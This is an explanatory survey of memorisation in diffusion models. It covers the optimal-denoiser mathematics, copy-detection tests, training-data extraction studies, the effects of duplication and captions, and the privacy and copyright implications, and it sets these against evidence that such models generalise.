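# Why diffusion models memorise training data, and why low-capacity models of them cannot explain it

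## How diffusion models are trained, and why a perfect fit would copy the data

A diffusion model is a computer program that generates new data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, works this way, and similar models generate video, sound and protein structures. The model first learns from a training set, a fixed collection of examples of the kind of data it is meant to generate.

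The function that best fits the training set has an exact formula, and a model that used it would only output training images. Real models do sometimes reproduce training images, but they often make images that are not in the training set. They must therefore depart from the best fit in some useful way. Researchers have offered several competing accounts of how, all of which start from the same few pieces of mathematics.

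### Adding noise and removing it

To a computer an image is a list of n numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. Many experiments on memorisation use CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs, each 32 pixels by 32, for which n is 3,072. Call the training examples xᵢ, with i running from 1 to N. Adding noise means adding an independent random number to each of the n entries:

z = xᵢ + σε

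Here ε is a list of n draws from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and the noise level σ scales them. The noisy point z looks like a grainy photograph when σ is small, and the photograph is no longer visible when σ is large. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) lets σ range from 0.002 to 80, for images whose pixel values are assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.5. Other papers also shrink the image as the noise grows, but Karras and colleagues showed that this only rescales the same process, so the version without shrinking is enough here.

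A denoiser is a function D(z, σ) that takes a noisy point and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean example. In practice it is a neural network, and for images usually a U-Net. A U-Net is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Its encoder reduces the image to coarser and coarser grids, and its decoder builds it back up to full size. Skip connections carry detail straight from the encoder to the decoder at the same resolution, so it does not have to pass through the coarsest grid.

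Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come close to the clean examples. The quantity it reduces is the training loss:

L(D) = average over i, σ and ε of λ(σ) · ‖D(xᵢ + σε, σ) − xᵢ‖²

The double bars with the square stand for squared distance, the sum of the squared differences over all n numbers. The weight λ(σ) lets the designer count some noise levels more heavily than others. To compute the loss, we pick a training image and a noise level, add the noise, run the denoiser, and measure how far its output is from the original image. This loss measures only denoising, and the score connects it to generating images.

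Write p(z; σ) for the probability density of noisy data at noise level σ, which is high where adding noise to an example is likely to land and low elsewhere. The score is the gradient of log p(z; σ). It is an arrow at each point z, showing the direction in which the log density rises fastest and how steeply. A sampler that knew the score at every noise level could move a random point towards regions where data are plausible. Computing the density itself is hopeless for images, but the score turns out to be easy to get, by a result that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, and many others cite as Tweedie's formula:

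score(z, σ) = (m(z, σ) − z) / σ²

In this formula m(z, σ) is the average of all the clean examples that could have produced z, each weighted by the probability that it did. That average is also the best possible denoiser, because the mean minimises the expected squared error. So we can get the score from a network trained only to remove noise, by subtracting the noisy point from the network's estimate and dividing by σ². We can check the formula on data that consist of one point at zero. Then m is zero everywhere and the formula gives −z/σ², which is the slope of the log of a bell curve centred on zero.

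Sampling runs the noise backwards. The sampler draws a point of pure noise at the highest σ, then lowers σ in steps. In the simplest scheme, going from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ changes the point as follows:

new z = (σ′/σ) · z + (1 − σ′/σ) · D(z, σ)

If a step halves the noise level, the point moves halfway to the denoiser's current estimate. Karras and colleagues used a more accurate two-stage version of this step and needed 35 runs of the network to make an image. They used the simple version for the last step, where σ′ is zero, so the old point drops out of the formula and the output is whatever the denoiser returns. Other samplers add a little fresh noise along the way but rely on the same score.

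With the exact score and small enough steps, the points at each noise level follow the density p(z; σ), and the final outputs follow the distribution of the clean data. Designers want this to be the underlying distribution, the unknown one that produced the training examples, such as the distribution of all small photographs of animals and vehicles. But the loss is an average over the empirical distribution, which puts a weight of 1/N on each training example and no weight anywhere else.

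### The best fit, worked out

Karras and colleagues derive a formula for the empirically optimal denoiser, the function that minimises the training loss. The loss averages over examples and then over noise, but at a fixed noise level σ the same total can be grouped by the noisy point z. Adding noise to example xᵢ produces z with a probability density given by the Gaussian centred on xᵢ, which is proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). The contribution of z to the loss is then the sum, over all N examples, of that density times ‖D(z, σ) − xᵢ‖², where D(z, σ) is the denoiser's output.

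Suppose the denoiser can be any function at all. Then its value at one point puts no constraint on its value at another, and we can minimise the loss separately for each z. What remains is a quadratic in the single unknown D(z, σ). Setting its derivative to zero means that the differences D(z, σ) − xᵢ, each multiplied by its density, must add up to zero. Solving for D gives

m(z, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

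The best answer is a weighted average of the training examples, with positive weights wᵢ that add up to one. The weights are the softmax (exponentiate each number, then divide by the total) of minus the squared distance from the noisy point z to each example, divided by 2σ². By Bayes' rule, wᵢ is the probability that z came from example xᵢ. So this average is the m in Tweedie's formula, computed for the empirical distribution instead of the underlying one.

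Suppose a noisy point lies at squared distance 1.0 from one training image and 1.2 from another, and all other images are ignored. The two weights depend on the distances only through the gap of 0.2, since anything common to both distances cancels in the division. The gap stays fixed as the noise falls, but dividing it by a smaller σ² shifts more weight to the nearer image. At σ² = 1, the exponents differ by 0.2/2 = 0.1 and the weights are about 0.525 and 0.475, so the best estimate is nearly an even blend of the two images. At σ² = 0.1, the exponents differ by 1 and the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. At σ² = 0.01, they differ by 10 and the nearer image takes about 0.99995 of the weight.

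With real images, the weights are already lopsided at high noise levels. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, computed bounds for a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over 20 of those images, a noise level of 2.25 or less guaranteed, with 95 per cent probability, that a noisy training image put more than 0.95 of the weight on its own original. A noise level of 2.25 is more than four times the standard deviation of the pixels, and a person would see only static. The original can still be identified because small differences add up over many pixels. Two images that differ by 0.5 in each of their 3,072 numbers are a squared distance of 768 apart, and this total can be detected even when noise hides the difference in any single number. The same calculation required a noise level of about 22.5 to guarantee a weight below 0.6. As σ grows further, the weights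 even out and the best estimate approaches the average of the whole training set, which is a featureless blur.

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that a sampler using this denoiser returns a training image if the last noise level before zero is small enough. As the step formula showed, the sampler's final output is the denoiser's own estimate, which is here a weighted average of training images. The weight of any farther image relative to the nearest one is exp(−gap/2σ²), where the gap is the difference between their squared distances. However small the gap, this ratio goes to zero as σ does, so the average approaches the nearest training image. The paper reaches the same conclusion for samplers that add fresh noise on the way.

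For the empirical distribution, the density p(z; σ) is a sum of N equal bell-shaped bumps of width σ, one centred on each training image. An exact sampler follows this density as σ decreases. When σ reaches zero, each bump has shrunk to a single point, so every sample is a copy of a training image, and the random starting noise determines only which one.

It would be a mistake to treat this as a remote limiting case that ordinary training never approaches. Gu and colleagues also show that the training loss splits into two parts:

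L(D) = C + average of λ(σ) · ‖D(z, σ) − m(z, σ)‖²

The constant C does not depend on the model. It arises because a noisy point could have come from more than one example, so even the best denoiser is sometimes wrong. In the case above, suppose the two images lie at right angles as seen from the noisy point, which puts them a squared distance of 2.2 apart. At σ² = 1, the smallest expected squared error at that point is then 0.525 × 0.475 × 2.2, or about 0.55. The rest of the loss is the model's distance from the copying denoiser, so training can lower the loss on its N examples only by bringing the network closer, on average, to a function that can only copy.

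The derivation assumed that the denoiser can be any function, but a real denoiser can represent only some functions. Its capacity is how complicated those functions can be. People often approximate capacity by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The U-Nets in recent CIFAR-10 experiments have from a few million to a few hundred million. This count is only a rough guide, because capacity also depends on the parameterisation, the formula or architecture that determines which functions the parameters can produce. A model is over-parameterised if it has enough parameters to fit its training set closely. Gu and colleagues state that reaching the optimum requires sufficient capacity, and that even this may not be enough. Because the loss is a simple quadratic in the denoiser's values but a complicated function of the network's parameters, training can stop before reaching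 the minimum.

### Why a perfect fit can be harmless elsewhere

In most of machine learning, a perfect fit to the training data is no longer considered a problem. The usual setting is supervised learning, where each example pairs an input with a correct answer, such as a photograph with the label "dog", and the model has to predict the answers for new inputs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks can predict well despite being flexible enough to fit random labels, which contradicted older theory that such flexible models would predict badly. The researchers replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. The networks took only slightly longer to reach zero training error than with the true labels, but did no better than chance on new images. They could even fit labels attached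 to images of pure noise.

These networks plainly had the capacity to memorise. Yet when they train on the true labels, the same networks have low error on both the training images and new ones, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. Theorists call this harmless kind of perfect fit benign overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when it occurs in the simplest model, a linear rule fitted to noisy data. Among all the rules that match the training data exactly, they took the one with the smallest coefficients and found conditions under which it predicts almost as well as any rule could. Having too many parameters is part of what makes this possible, because the directions in parameter space that hardly matter for prediction must greatly outnumber the training examples.

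Diffusion models, unlike classifiers, cannot fit their training data perfectly and still generalise. Yoon, Choi and colleagues put this most sharply in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, where they argue that memorisation and generalisation exclude each other. Marion and Wu (2026) base their whole position on this contrast in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, and trace it to the noise in the training loss. A classifier with zero training error has met N conditions, one at each training input, and can behave in countless ways between those inputs. Some of these ways predict well, and training may find one. The denoising loss has only one minimiser, the denoiser that copies the training data. This is because Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so the loss covers every point z at every noise level in use, and the copying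 denoiser is the best answer at each.

The two tasks also differ in what counts as success. A classifier can correctly label a training photograph by repeating the label it stored, but a generator that repeats a stored photograph has not made a new image.

The conflict would disappear if the training set were so dense that drawing from it was as good as drawing from the underlying distribution, but no image dataset will be that dense. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many examples this takes for data that spread out in all n dimensions. With about n to the power n examples, the two distributions become indistinguishable in high dimensions, and memorising is then the same as generalising. If the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of n, a gap always remains. For CIFAR-10-sized images, n to the power n has more than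 10,000 digits. Real images probably vary in far fewer independent directions than they have pixels (the number of such directions is the intrinsic dimension, d), which should greatly reduce the requirement, but hardly to the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set.

### What counts as a copy

In supervised learning, generalisation means only that a model does about as well on new data as on its training data. For generative models, Marion and Wu split it into novelty, which is the absence of copies among the generated samples, and fidelity, which is how closely the samples follow the underlying distribution. Generalisation requires both, which rules out a model that outputs pure static (perfect novelty but no fidelity) as well as one that outputs its training images (high fidelity but no novelty). Memorisation means generating near-copies of training examples. It is a matter of degree,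 because a model may copy in only some of its samples, and researchers usually report the share of samples that are copies.

Yoon and colleagues count a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Requiring an exact match would miss copies, since a generated image differs from its source by at least a trace of leftover noise. A simple cut-off on distance would wrongly count some plain pictures of sky, which are close to many other pictures of sky without copying any of them. Comparing the two distances avoids this, because a plain sky has many neighbours at similar distances, while a real copy is very close to one training image and far from the rest. The one-third threshold has no theoretical basis, but Gu and colleagues adopted it because it agrees well with what people judge to be a copy. Buchanan and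 colleagues state the rule with squared distances, where a third becomes a ninth.

In the two-image case, the denoiser's estimate lies on the line between the two images, and the ratio of its smaller distance to its larger one equals the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger. At σ² = 1 that ratio is about 0.9, so the estimate is not a copy under the rule. It becomes one when σ² falls below about 0.09 and the ratio drops below one third. At σ² = 0.01 the ratio is less than one part in 20,000. Dodson and colleagues ran the same kind of check with 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They added noise to test images that were not among the 1,000 and applied the empirically optimal denoiser once. Below a noise level of about 0.3, almost every result counted as a copy of a training image.

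The distance ratio can miss some copies. It compares images pixel by pixel, so a copy that the model has mirrored, cropped or shifted slightly can look far from its source. For this reason, Gu and colleagues switched off data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered versions of the images during training. The test may also miss a perfect copy of an image that appears twice in the training set, because the copy then has two neighbours at almost no distance and the ratio can take any value up to one. Duplicates are less of a problem in a curated set like CIFAR-10 than in the huge collections scraped from the web.

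The other common test uses a neural network to compare images. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called SSCD for content moderation, where a platform has to recognise banned pictures that users have edited. SSCD turns each image into a descriptor, a short list of numbers. The researchers trained it on images they had flipped, cropped, blurred, compressed, covered with text or emoji, or partly mixed with other images, so that it learned to give versions of the same image similar descriptors and different images dissimilar ones. The similarity score of two images is the cosine of the angle between their descriptors, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The paper defines two images as copies if they come from the same two-dimensional source, so successive frames of a video do not count.

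To test whether a generated image is a copy, researchers find its highest similarity score against the training set and call it a copy if the score passes a threshold. Marion and Wu use a threshold of 0.6. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) uses 0.5, and warns that the search probably misses some true matches and that images with very simple textures can score high without being copies. Buchanan and colleagues object to feature-based tests themselves, because they replace the question of what memorisation is with the question of how one particular network's features relate to images, which is also not well understood. They prefer the distance ratio for theoretical work, where the data are synthetic and uncropped. For photographs at web scale, the similarity score is more practical because it can catch an edited copy that a pixel comparison would miss. Copying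 rates depend on the test and its threshold, so rates from papers that chose differently are not directly comparable.

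## The evidence that diffusion models reproduce training images

Training pushes a network towards a denoiser that can only copy, but the network may stop well short of that, so only experiments can settle whether real models copy. With few enough training images, almost all their samples are copies. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained a small U-Net with 3.9 million parameters on 100 CIFAR-10 images and drew 500 samples from it. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to some training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between a real image and its nearest neighbour. Of the 500 samples, 483 were copies. The same network trained on all 50,000 images produced none.

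In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues saw the same pattern in photographs of faces. They compared models trained on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 pictures from the Celeb-A collection of celebrity portraits, generating 10,000 images from each. Most images from the 300-picture model were extremely close to a training picture. The 3,000-picture model still occasionally made blatant copies. With all 30,000 pictures, the generated faces were on average no closer to the training pictures than those pictures were to each other. Sets as small as the first two are unlikely to contain the same picture twice, so copying does not depend on duplicates.

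### Copies from large models

Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion v1.4 copied some of its training images, even though it had trained on more than two billion captioned pictures from LAION, a public dataset of images found on the web. They took 9,000 captions at random from a LAION subset, generated an image from each and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88 per cent, had an SSCD similarity score above 0.5 with a training image. This test detects partial copies as well as whole ones. In one match, the generated scene was the same as a training photograph except for the painting in it. The researchers saw no significant copying in 100,000 images from another model, which was trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

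Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. The whole image had to match, with a root-mean-square difference from the original of at most 0.15 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in all. They found copies of 94 different training images, and inspecting the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye raised the total to 109. Some copies were within 0.05 of the original. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

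The same researchers tested Imagen, an unreleased Google model whose developers had written that they did "not find overfitting to be an issue". They again generated 500 images for each of the 1,000 most duplicated captions, and identified 23 copied training images. Imagen also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training set, each of which appeared only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures in its training set. Nasr and colleagues attributed the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset, though they could not vary these one at a time.

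They had more control with CIFAR-10, where they trained 16 models, each on a random half of the dataset, and generated about a million images. They used a variant of the distance-ratio test that compares each generated image's distance to its nearest training image with its average distance to the 50 nearest. They found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5 per cent of the dataset. Majhi and Bagchi found no copies in 500 samples from their full-data model, which is compatible with this result because, at one newly copied image per 800 or so samples, a batch of 500 would often contain none.

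The two headline figures for Stable Diffusion, 1.88 per cent and 94 in 175 million, count different things. The first is the share of generated images that contain copied material. The second is the number of different training images that the model reproduced whole, with each counted once however often it appeared. *SolidMark* (2025) calls the first standard reconstructive memorisation and the second pixel-level memorisation, and notes that neither has a precise mathematical definition.

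A comparison with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, suggests that the denoising objective is part of the cause. In a GAN, one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The first network never receives a training image and learns only from the second network's output, whereas a denoiser is trained to reconstruct training images. Nasr and colleagues drew a million samples from each of seven published CIFAR-10 models. The five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150 different training images, and the two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301. The best GAN and the best diffusion model had the same score for image quality, but the diffusion model copied twice as many images. The models also differed in design and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective, but the difference is in the direction expected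 from the mathematics.

### Duplicated images

Some pictures appear hundreds of times in a collection scraped from the web, and each copy adds an equal term to the training loss. In the empirically optimal denoiser, an image that appears k times therefore has k times the weight before normalisation. In the earlier example, a noisy point lay at squared distances of 1.0 and 1.2 from two training images. At σ² = 1, the nearer image had a weight of 0.525, and the best estimate was a nearly even blend of the two. If the nearer image appears 100 times, its weight rises to 0.991 at the same noise level, and the best estimate is nearly a copy of it. The network also trains on that image 100 times as often, which gives it more chances to fit the image.

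If every image appeared equally often, the factor k would cancel. Similarly, Somepalli and colleagues argue that repeating a whole dataset 1,000 times should give the same model if the number of training updates stays the same. Only uneven repetition should matter, and images in LAION are repeated very unevenly. In the subset that they searched, a randomly chosen image appeared 11.6 times on average, while the training images that generated images matched most closely appeared 34.1 times. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates, but they had searched among duplicated images, which inflates that share.

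*From Modes to Memories* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing which images to duplicate. It trained a 50-million-parameter model on all of CIFAR-10, with 64 of the images repeated between 2 and 800 times each. Of 50,000 generated samples, 16,605 were copies of one of those 64 images. The repeated images made up roughly a fifth of the enlarged training set but a third of the output.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying less than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, retrained their model and counted the copied images again. The number fell from 1,280 to 986, so about three quarters remained. They expected a larger effect on web-scale data, where copying was more strongly correlated with duplication.

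### Captions

*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, by the five researchers who wrote *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, found that duplicated images only partly explain copying. The study identified about 50 pictures that each appeared at least 250 times in part of LAION, and gave their captions to Stable Diffusion. Version 1.4 copied some of the pictures, but only those whose duplicates also had similar captions.

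One reason for this follows from the best-fit formula. A text-to-image denoiser receives the caption along with the noisy image. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) notes that the denoiser's best estimate then averages only the training examples that match the caption. If only one image has that caption, the best estimate is that image at every noise level, however large the rest of the dataset is.

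To test the role of captions directly, the researchers continued training Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a small set of photographs and varied only the text. Copying was lowest when every photograph had the same caption, "An image", and highest when each had its own description. Unique strings of random words fell in between. According to the best-fit formula, a random string should work as well as a description, since either one singles out its image. The difference suggests that the network more easily connects an image with words that describe it, which the formula does not take into account. When the researchers repeated images with up to 20 different captions each, copying fell as the number of repeats rose, whereas it increased when the caption was repeated along with the image.

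Part of a training caption can be enough to make a diffusion model reproduce something from its training images. Somepalli and colleagues found that when a prompt to Stable Diffusion v1.4 contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20 per cent of the generated images showed one particular sofa from the training data, whatever artwork the rest of the prompt described.

### What a low copying rate shows

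Prompts taken from the training captions may trigger more copying than ordinary use does, so *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100,000 prompts written by real users. It compared the generated images with about 400 million training images, roughly 40 per cent of the dataset, and about 1.2 per cent of them scored above 0.5 for similarity to a training image. Some of these were false matches, but the search would also have missed copies of images in the rest of the dataset. Even if the true rate were several times higher, most of Stable Diffusion's output would not be detectable copies, so the trained network must be far from the function that minimises its training loss.

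The low average is much weaker evidence about any particular image, because copying is concentrated in certain images and prompts. A model with an overall rate near zero can still return the same photograph a fifth of the time or more when a user types the right words. A low rate can also produce many copies in total. At 1.2 per cent, a service that made a million images a day would produce 12,000 probable copies. Every rate also depends on which prompts the researchers chose and how much of the training data they could search, so no single number describes a model's copying rate.

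Majhi and Bagchi object that studies of copying usually report scores above a threshold without reporting how often an image that was not memorised would score as high. A picture generated from a caption resembles the training image with that caption more than it resembles a random image, because the caption describes both. When they ranked images against random ones, 596 of 2,365 images that Stable Diffusion had not memorised were classed as memorised. They then took suspected copies from MemBench, a benchmark of memorised images and the prompts that trigger them, and compared each with control images whose own captions had gone through the same process. With no more than 5 per cent expected errors among the images it certified, this corrected test confirmed 36 of 61 as memorised by Stable Diffusion v1.4. A version sensitive to occasional copies confirmed 46. Some of the field's published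 counts may therefore be too high, but the stricter test still finds copying.

### Newer image, video and audio models

That audit dates from October 2026 but tested a model from 2022. Stable Diffusion v1.4 remains the standard test case largely because *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) provides a list of 500 prompts that make it copy. According to *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), no such datasets were available for newer models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) still found verified benchmarks limited for SDXL, a successor with a larger U-Net, so it created a test case by training SDXL further on 51 of the images that v1.4 is known to copy. This experiment can test a remedy, but it cannot measure how often the released version of SDXL copies.

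The limited evidence suggests that cleaner training data has reduced the most blatant copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes whole-image copies as much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates, and for that reason its experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.0 cover only partial copies. Partial copies, also called template copies, reproduce most of a training image but vary in some region. Webster found that they persist in systems trained on deduplicated data, and recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4. This is probably because duplicate filters can miss images that share a layout but differ in one region. Commercial systems with secret training sets are harder to study because outside researchers cannot search for the originals.

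Video diffusion models also copy their training data. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) separate the copying of content from the copying of motion, because a person's gait can identify them even when their appearance has changed. They count a video's content as copied if any frame reproduces a training frame or picture, since a single frame can expose a person's face. For motion, they compare how each pixel moves over a few consecutive frames, and ignore still scenes and camera pans. The content measure agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 generated videos.

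Chen and colleagues then found memorisation in every open video model they tested. Many such models start from an image generator, and the copies included pictures from that generator's training set as well as video clips. Models that companies had trained further on private, higher-quality footage still reproduced public clips from their earlier training. The researchers infer that these models may also reproduce the private footage, though outsiders cannot check this.

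*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that copying by audio models can be measured but that few developers measure it. Among major releases, it names the song generator YuE as an exception. Independent studies it reviews found that audio diffusion models, like image models, copy more when their training sets are smaller. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) presents a method that reduces copying at generation time by steering each sampling step away from memorised recordings.

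### Traces of training data without copies

A model can treat its training examples differently from other data without reproducing any of them. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters, 2026), a study from Télécom Paris and the music-streaming company Deezer, measured this difference in flow matching. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion and underlies the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 image generators. It mixes a clean example with noise in proportions λ and 1 − λ, and trains a network to predict the clean example minus the noise. As with a denoiser, we can turn the prediction into an estimate of the clean example and measure its error.

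The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter network on about 200 hours of classical piano recordings and stopped when its error on separate validation recordings levelled off, the usual precaution against overfitting. The network still reconstructed 5,000 training excerpts more accurately than 5,000 excerpts it had not been trained on. This advantage was largest at intermediate noise levels and almost disappeared when the mixture of music and noise was nearly all one or the other.

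Their explanation for the peak starts with the part of the task that a linear rule can solve. Suppose the noise and the data both follow bell curves, with variances s₀² and s₁². The covariance between the mixture and the network's target is then λs₁² − (1 − λ)s₀², which is zero at λ = s₀²/(s₀² + s₁²). A linear rule is useless at that point, so the network has to rely on finer structure, and a finite sample makes it hard to separate general structure from details of the particular examples. The full version of the formula predicted a peak at 0.52 for the piano data, and the measured peak lay between 0.5 and 0.6. For photographs of faces, whose statistics are further from a bell curve, the advantage had the same shape but the predicted position was wrong.

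The advantage had been growing since the earliest stage of training, while the validation error was still falling, so a developer who watched only the validation error would have missed it. Using the errors at 11 mixtures as input, a simple classifier could tell training excerpts from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a pair with one excerpt of each kind correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nasr and colleagues had reported a similar result for CIFAR-10, where they could identify 71 per cent of training images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. These methods therefore detect far more of the training set than the models ever reproduce as copies. The piano result comes from a fairly small dataset, and Sesmat and colleagues leave open how strong the signal is at the scale of FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

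### Privacy and copyright

Both kinds of evidence matter for privacy. Of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion, 58 per cent were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Those pictures were already public, but other researchers had proposed using diffusion models to generate medical images that could be shared in place of real patients' scans. A model that copies its training scans would defeat that purpose. Even a model that only leaves traces of them could reveal that a certain person's scan was in a hospital's training set, and hence that the person was a patient there.

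Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, define memorisation for lawyers, because much depends on the term's meaning in copyright disputes. Under their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The definition concerns what the model contains, even if the model never generates the copy in ordinary use. They use "regurgitation" only for when a model outputs a near-copy, and "extraction" for when a user deliberately makes it do so.

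The distinction bears on OpenAI's defence when the *New York Times* sued it over copied articles. OpenAI argued that the newspaper had manipulated the system into producing them. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a prompt can only draw out what training has already put into the model. They conclude that a model which has memorised a work is itself a "copy" of that work under United States copyright law. They take no position on whether such a copy is unlawful, or on any pending case. Courts elsewhere apply other rules. In November 2025 Getty Images largely lost a British lawsuit over an AI image generator, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

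The definition also changes how we should judge remedies that act only when the model generates an image. Majhi and Bagchi tried several on the images they had certified in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their test missed two thirds of the images after random changes to the prompts, and all of them after a method that adjusts the prompt's numerical representation. These changes left the network's parameters as they were, and the original prompts would still reproduce the images, so by Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition the model had still memorised them.

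## The evidence that diffusion models learn the underlying distribution

Most images from large diffusion models are not detectable copies of training images. Many researchers draw the stronger conclusion that a model trained on enough images learns the underlying distribution and stops depending on the particular images it saw. Their best evidence is that two networks trained on sets with no images in common can generate almost the same new picture. This result needs explaining because learning a distribution in thousands of dimensions should take far more data than any dataset contains.

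### The curse of dimensionality

The most direct way to estimate an unknown distribution is to divide the space of possible examples into cells and count the training examples in each. For a single measurement with ten cells, a few hundred examples are enough. Two measurements need 100 cells, three need 1,000, and n need 10ⁿ. Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Even if every pixel could only be dark or light, there would be 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures of 80 by 80 pixels, a number with more than 1,900 digits. Nearly all the cells would be empty, and the counts could not distinguish plausible empty cells from implausible ones.

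The curse of dimensionality makes it infeasible to estimate a high-dimensional distribution without strong constraints on the possible answers, as Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. Real photographs obey such constraints. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a method that assumes this can estimate how probable a picture is even if it is unlike any in the training set. Researchers call these built-in assumptions inductive biases. In a diffusion model, they come from the network's architecture and the way training adjusts its weights.

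The empirically optimal denoiser makes no such assumptions, so it suffers the full curse of dimensionality. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) calculated how much it helps to restrict a denoiser to estimating each pixel from only the patch of the noisy image around it. For images of L by L pixels, the data this denoiser needs grow as exp(L^ε), where ε measures how far the images depart from scale invariance, the property of having the same statistics at every magnification. For real photographs, ε is about 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, doubling the width and height multiplies the exponent by about 1.23, whereas an exponent proportional to the number of pixels would grow fourfold. A suitably restricted denoiser can therefore work with a modest dataset. Whether trained networks do the same is an experimental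 question.

### Two networks with no training image in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues start from an inequality that connects denoising with the distribution a model has learned:

distance ≤ ∫ [E(σ) − E*(σ)] σ⁻³ dσ

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the underlying distribution and the model's, which is zero only if the two are identical. E(σ) is the trained denoiser's average squared error on new images at noise level σ, and E*(σ) is the smallest error any denoiser could achieve. If E(σ) is close to E*(σ) at every noise level, the model's distribution must therefore be close to the underlying one, but nobody knows E*(σ) for photographs.

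The researchers instead separated two sources of error. Model variance is how much the learned function changes when the network is trained on a different sample of images. Model bias is how far the functions the network tends to learn are from the true one. We can measure variance without knowing the true function, by training two networks on different images and comparing them.

They used CelebA portraits reduced to 80 by 80 pixels and a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters. As a preliminary check, they trained the network on sets of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000 portraits, and compared its denoising error on training images with its error on new ones. With a single training image, the network denoised that image very well and new ones badly. With 100,000, the two errors were essentially the same at every noise level.

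In the main experiment, Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed near-duplicates and drew pairs of training sets that shared no images. They trained one network on each set and started both samplers from the same noise. With up to 100 portraits per set, each network returned a near-copy from its own set, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training portraits but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical portraits that did not resemble anything in their training sets.

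Stored images cannot explain this match, because neither network was trained on the other's images. The match is also stronger evidence than equal errors on training images and new ones, since two different functions can have the same average error. The result held for bedroom photographs, again with 100,000 per set. It also held for a simpler convolutional network with 700,000 parameters and no coarse grids, trained separately on two sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 by 32 pixels.

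Larger images needed more training data, but not in proportion to their size. Moving from 80 by 80 to 160 by 160 pixels took far fewer additional images than moving from 40 by 40 to 80 by 80, although the researchers also enlarged the network each time. Even with 100,000 portraits, the two samplers did not always agree. From one starting noise, they followed similar paths for about half the process, then diverged and produced different faces.

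### Agreement between different kinds of network

The two networks in each of these pairs had the same architecture, which might be why they agreed. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10 that differed in architecture, training loss, sampler and how noise was added. Some were U-Nets and one was a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each pair of models, they generated images from the same 10,000 starting noises and counted a match when the SSCD similarity score was above 0.6. Even the least similar pair matched on 70 per cent of the noises.

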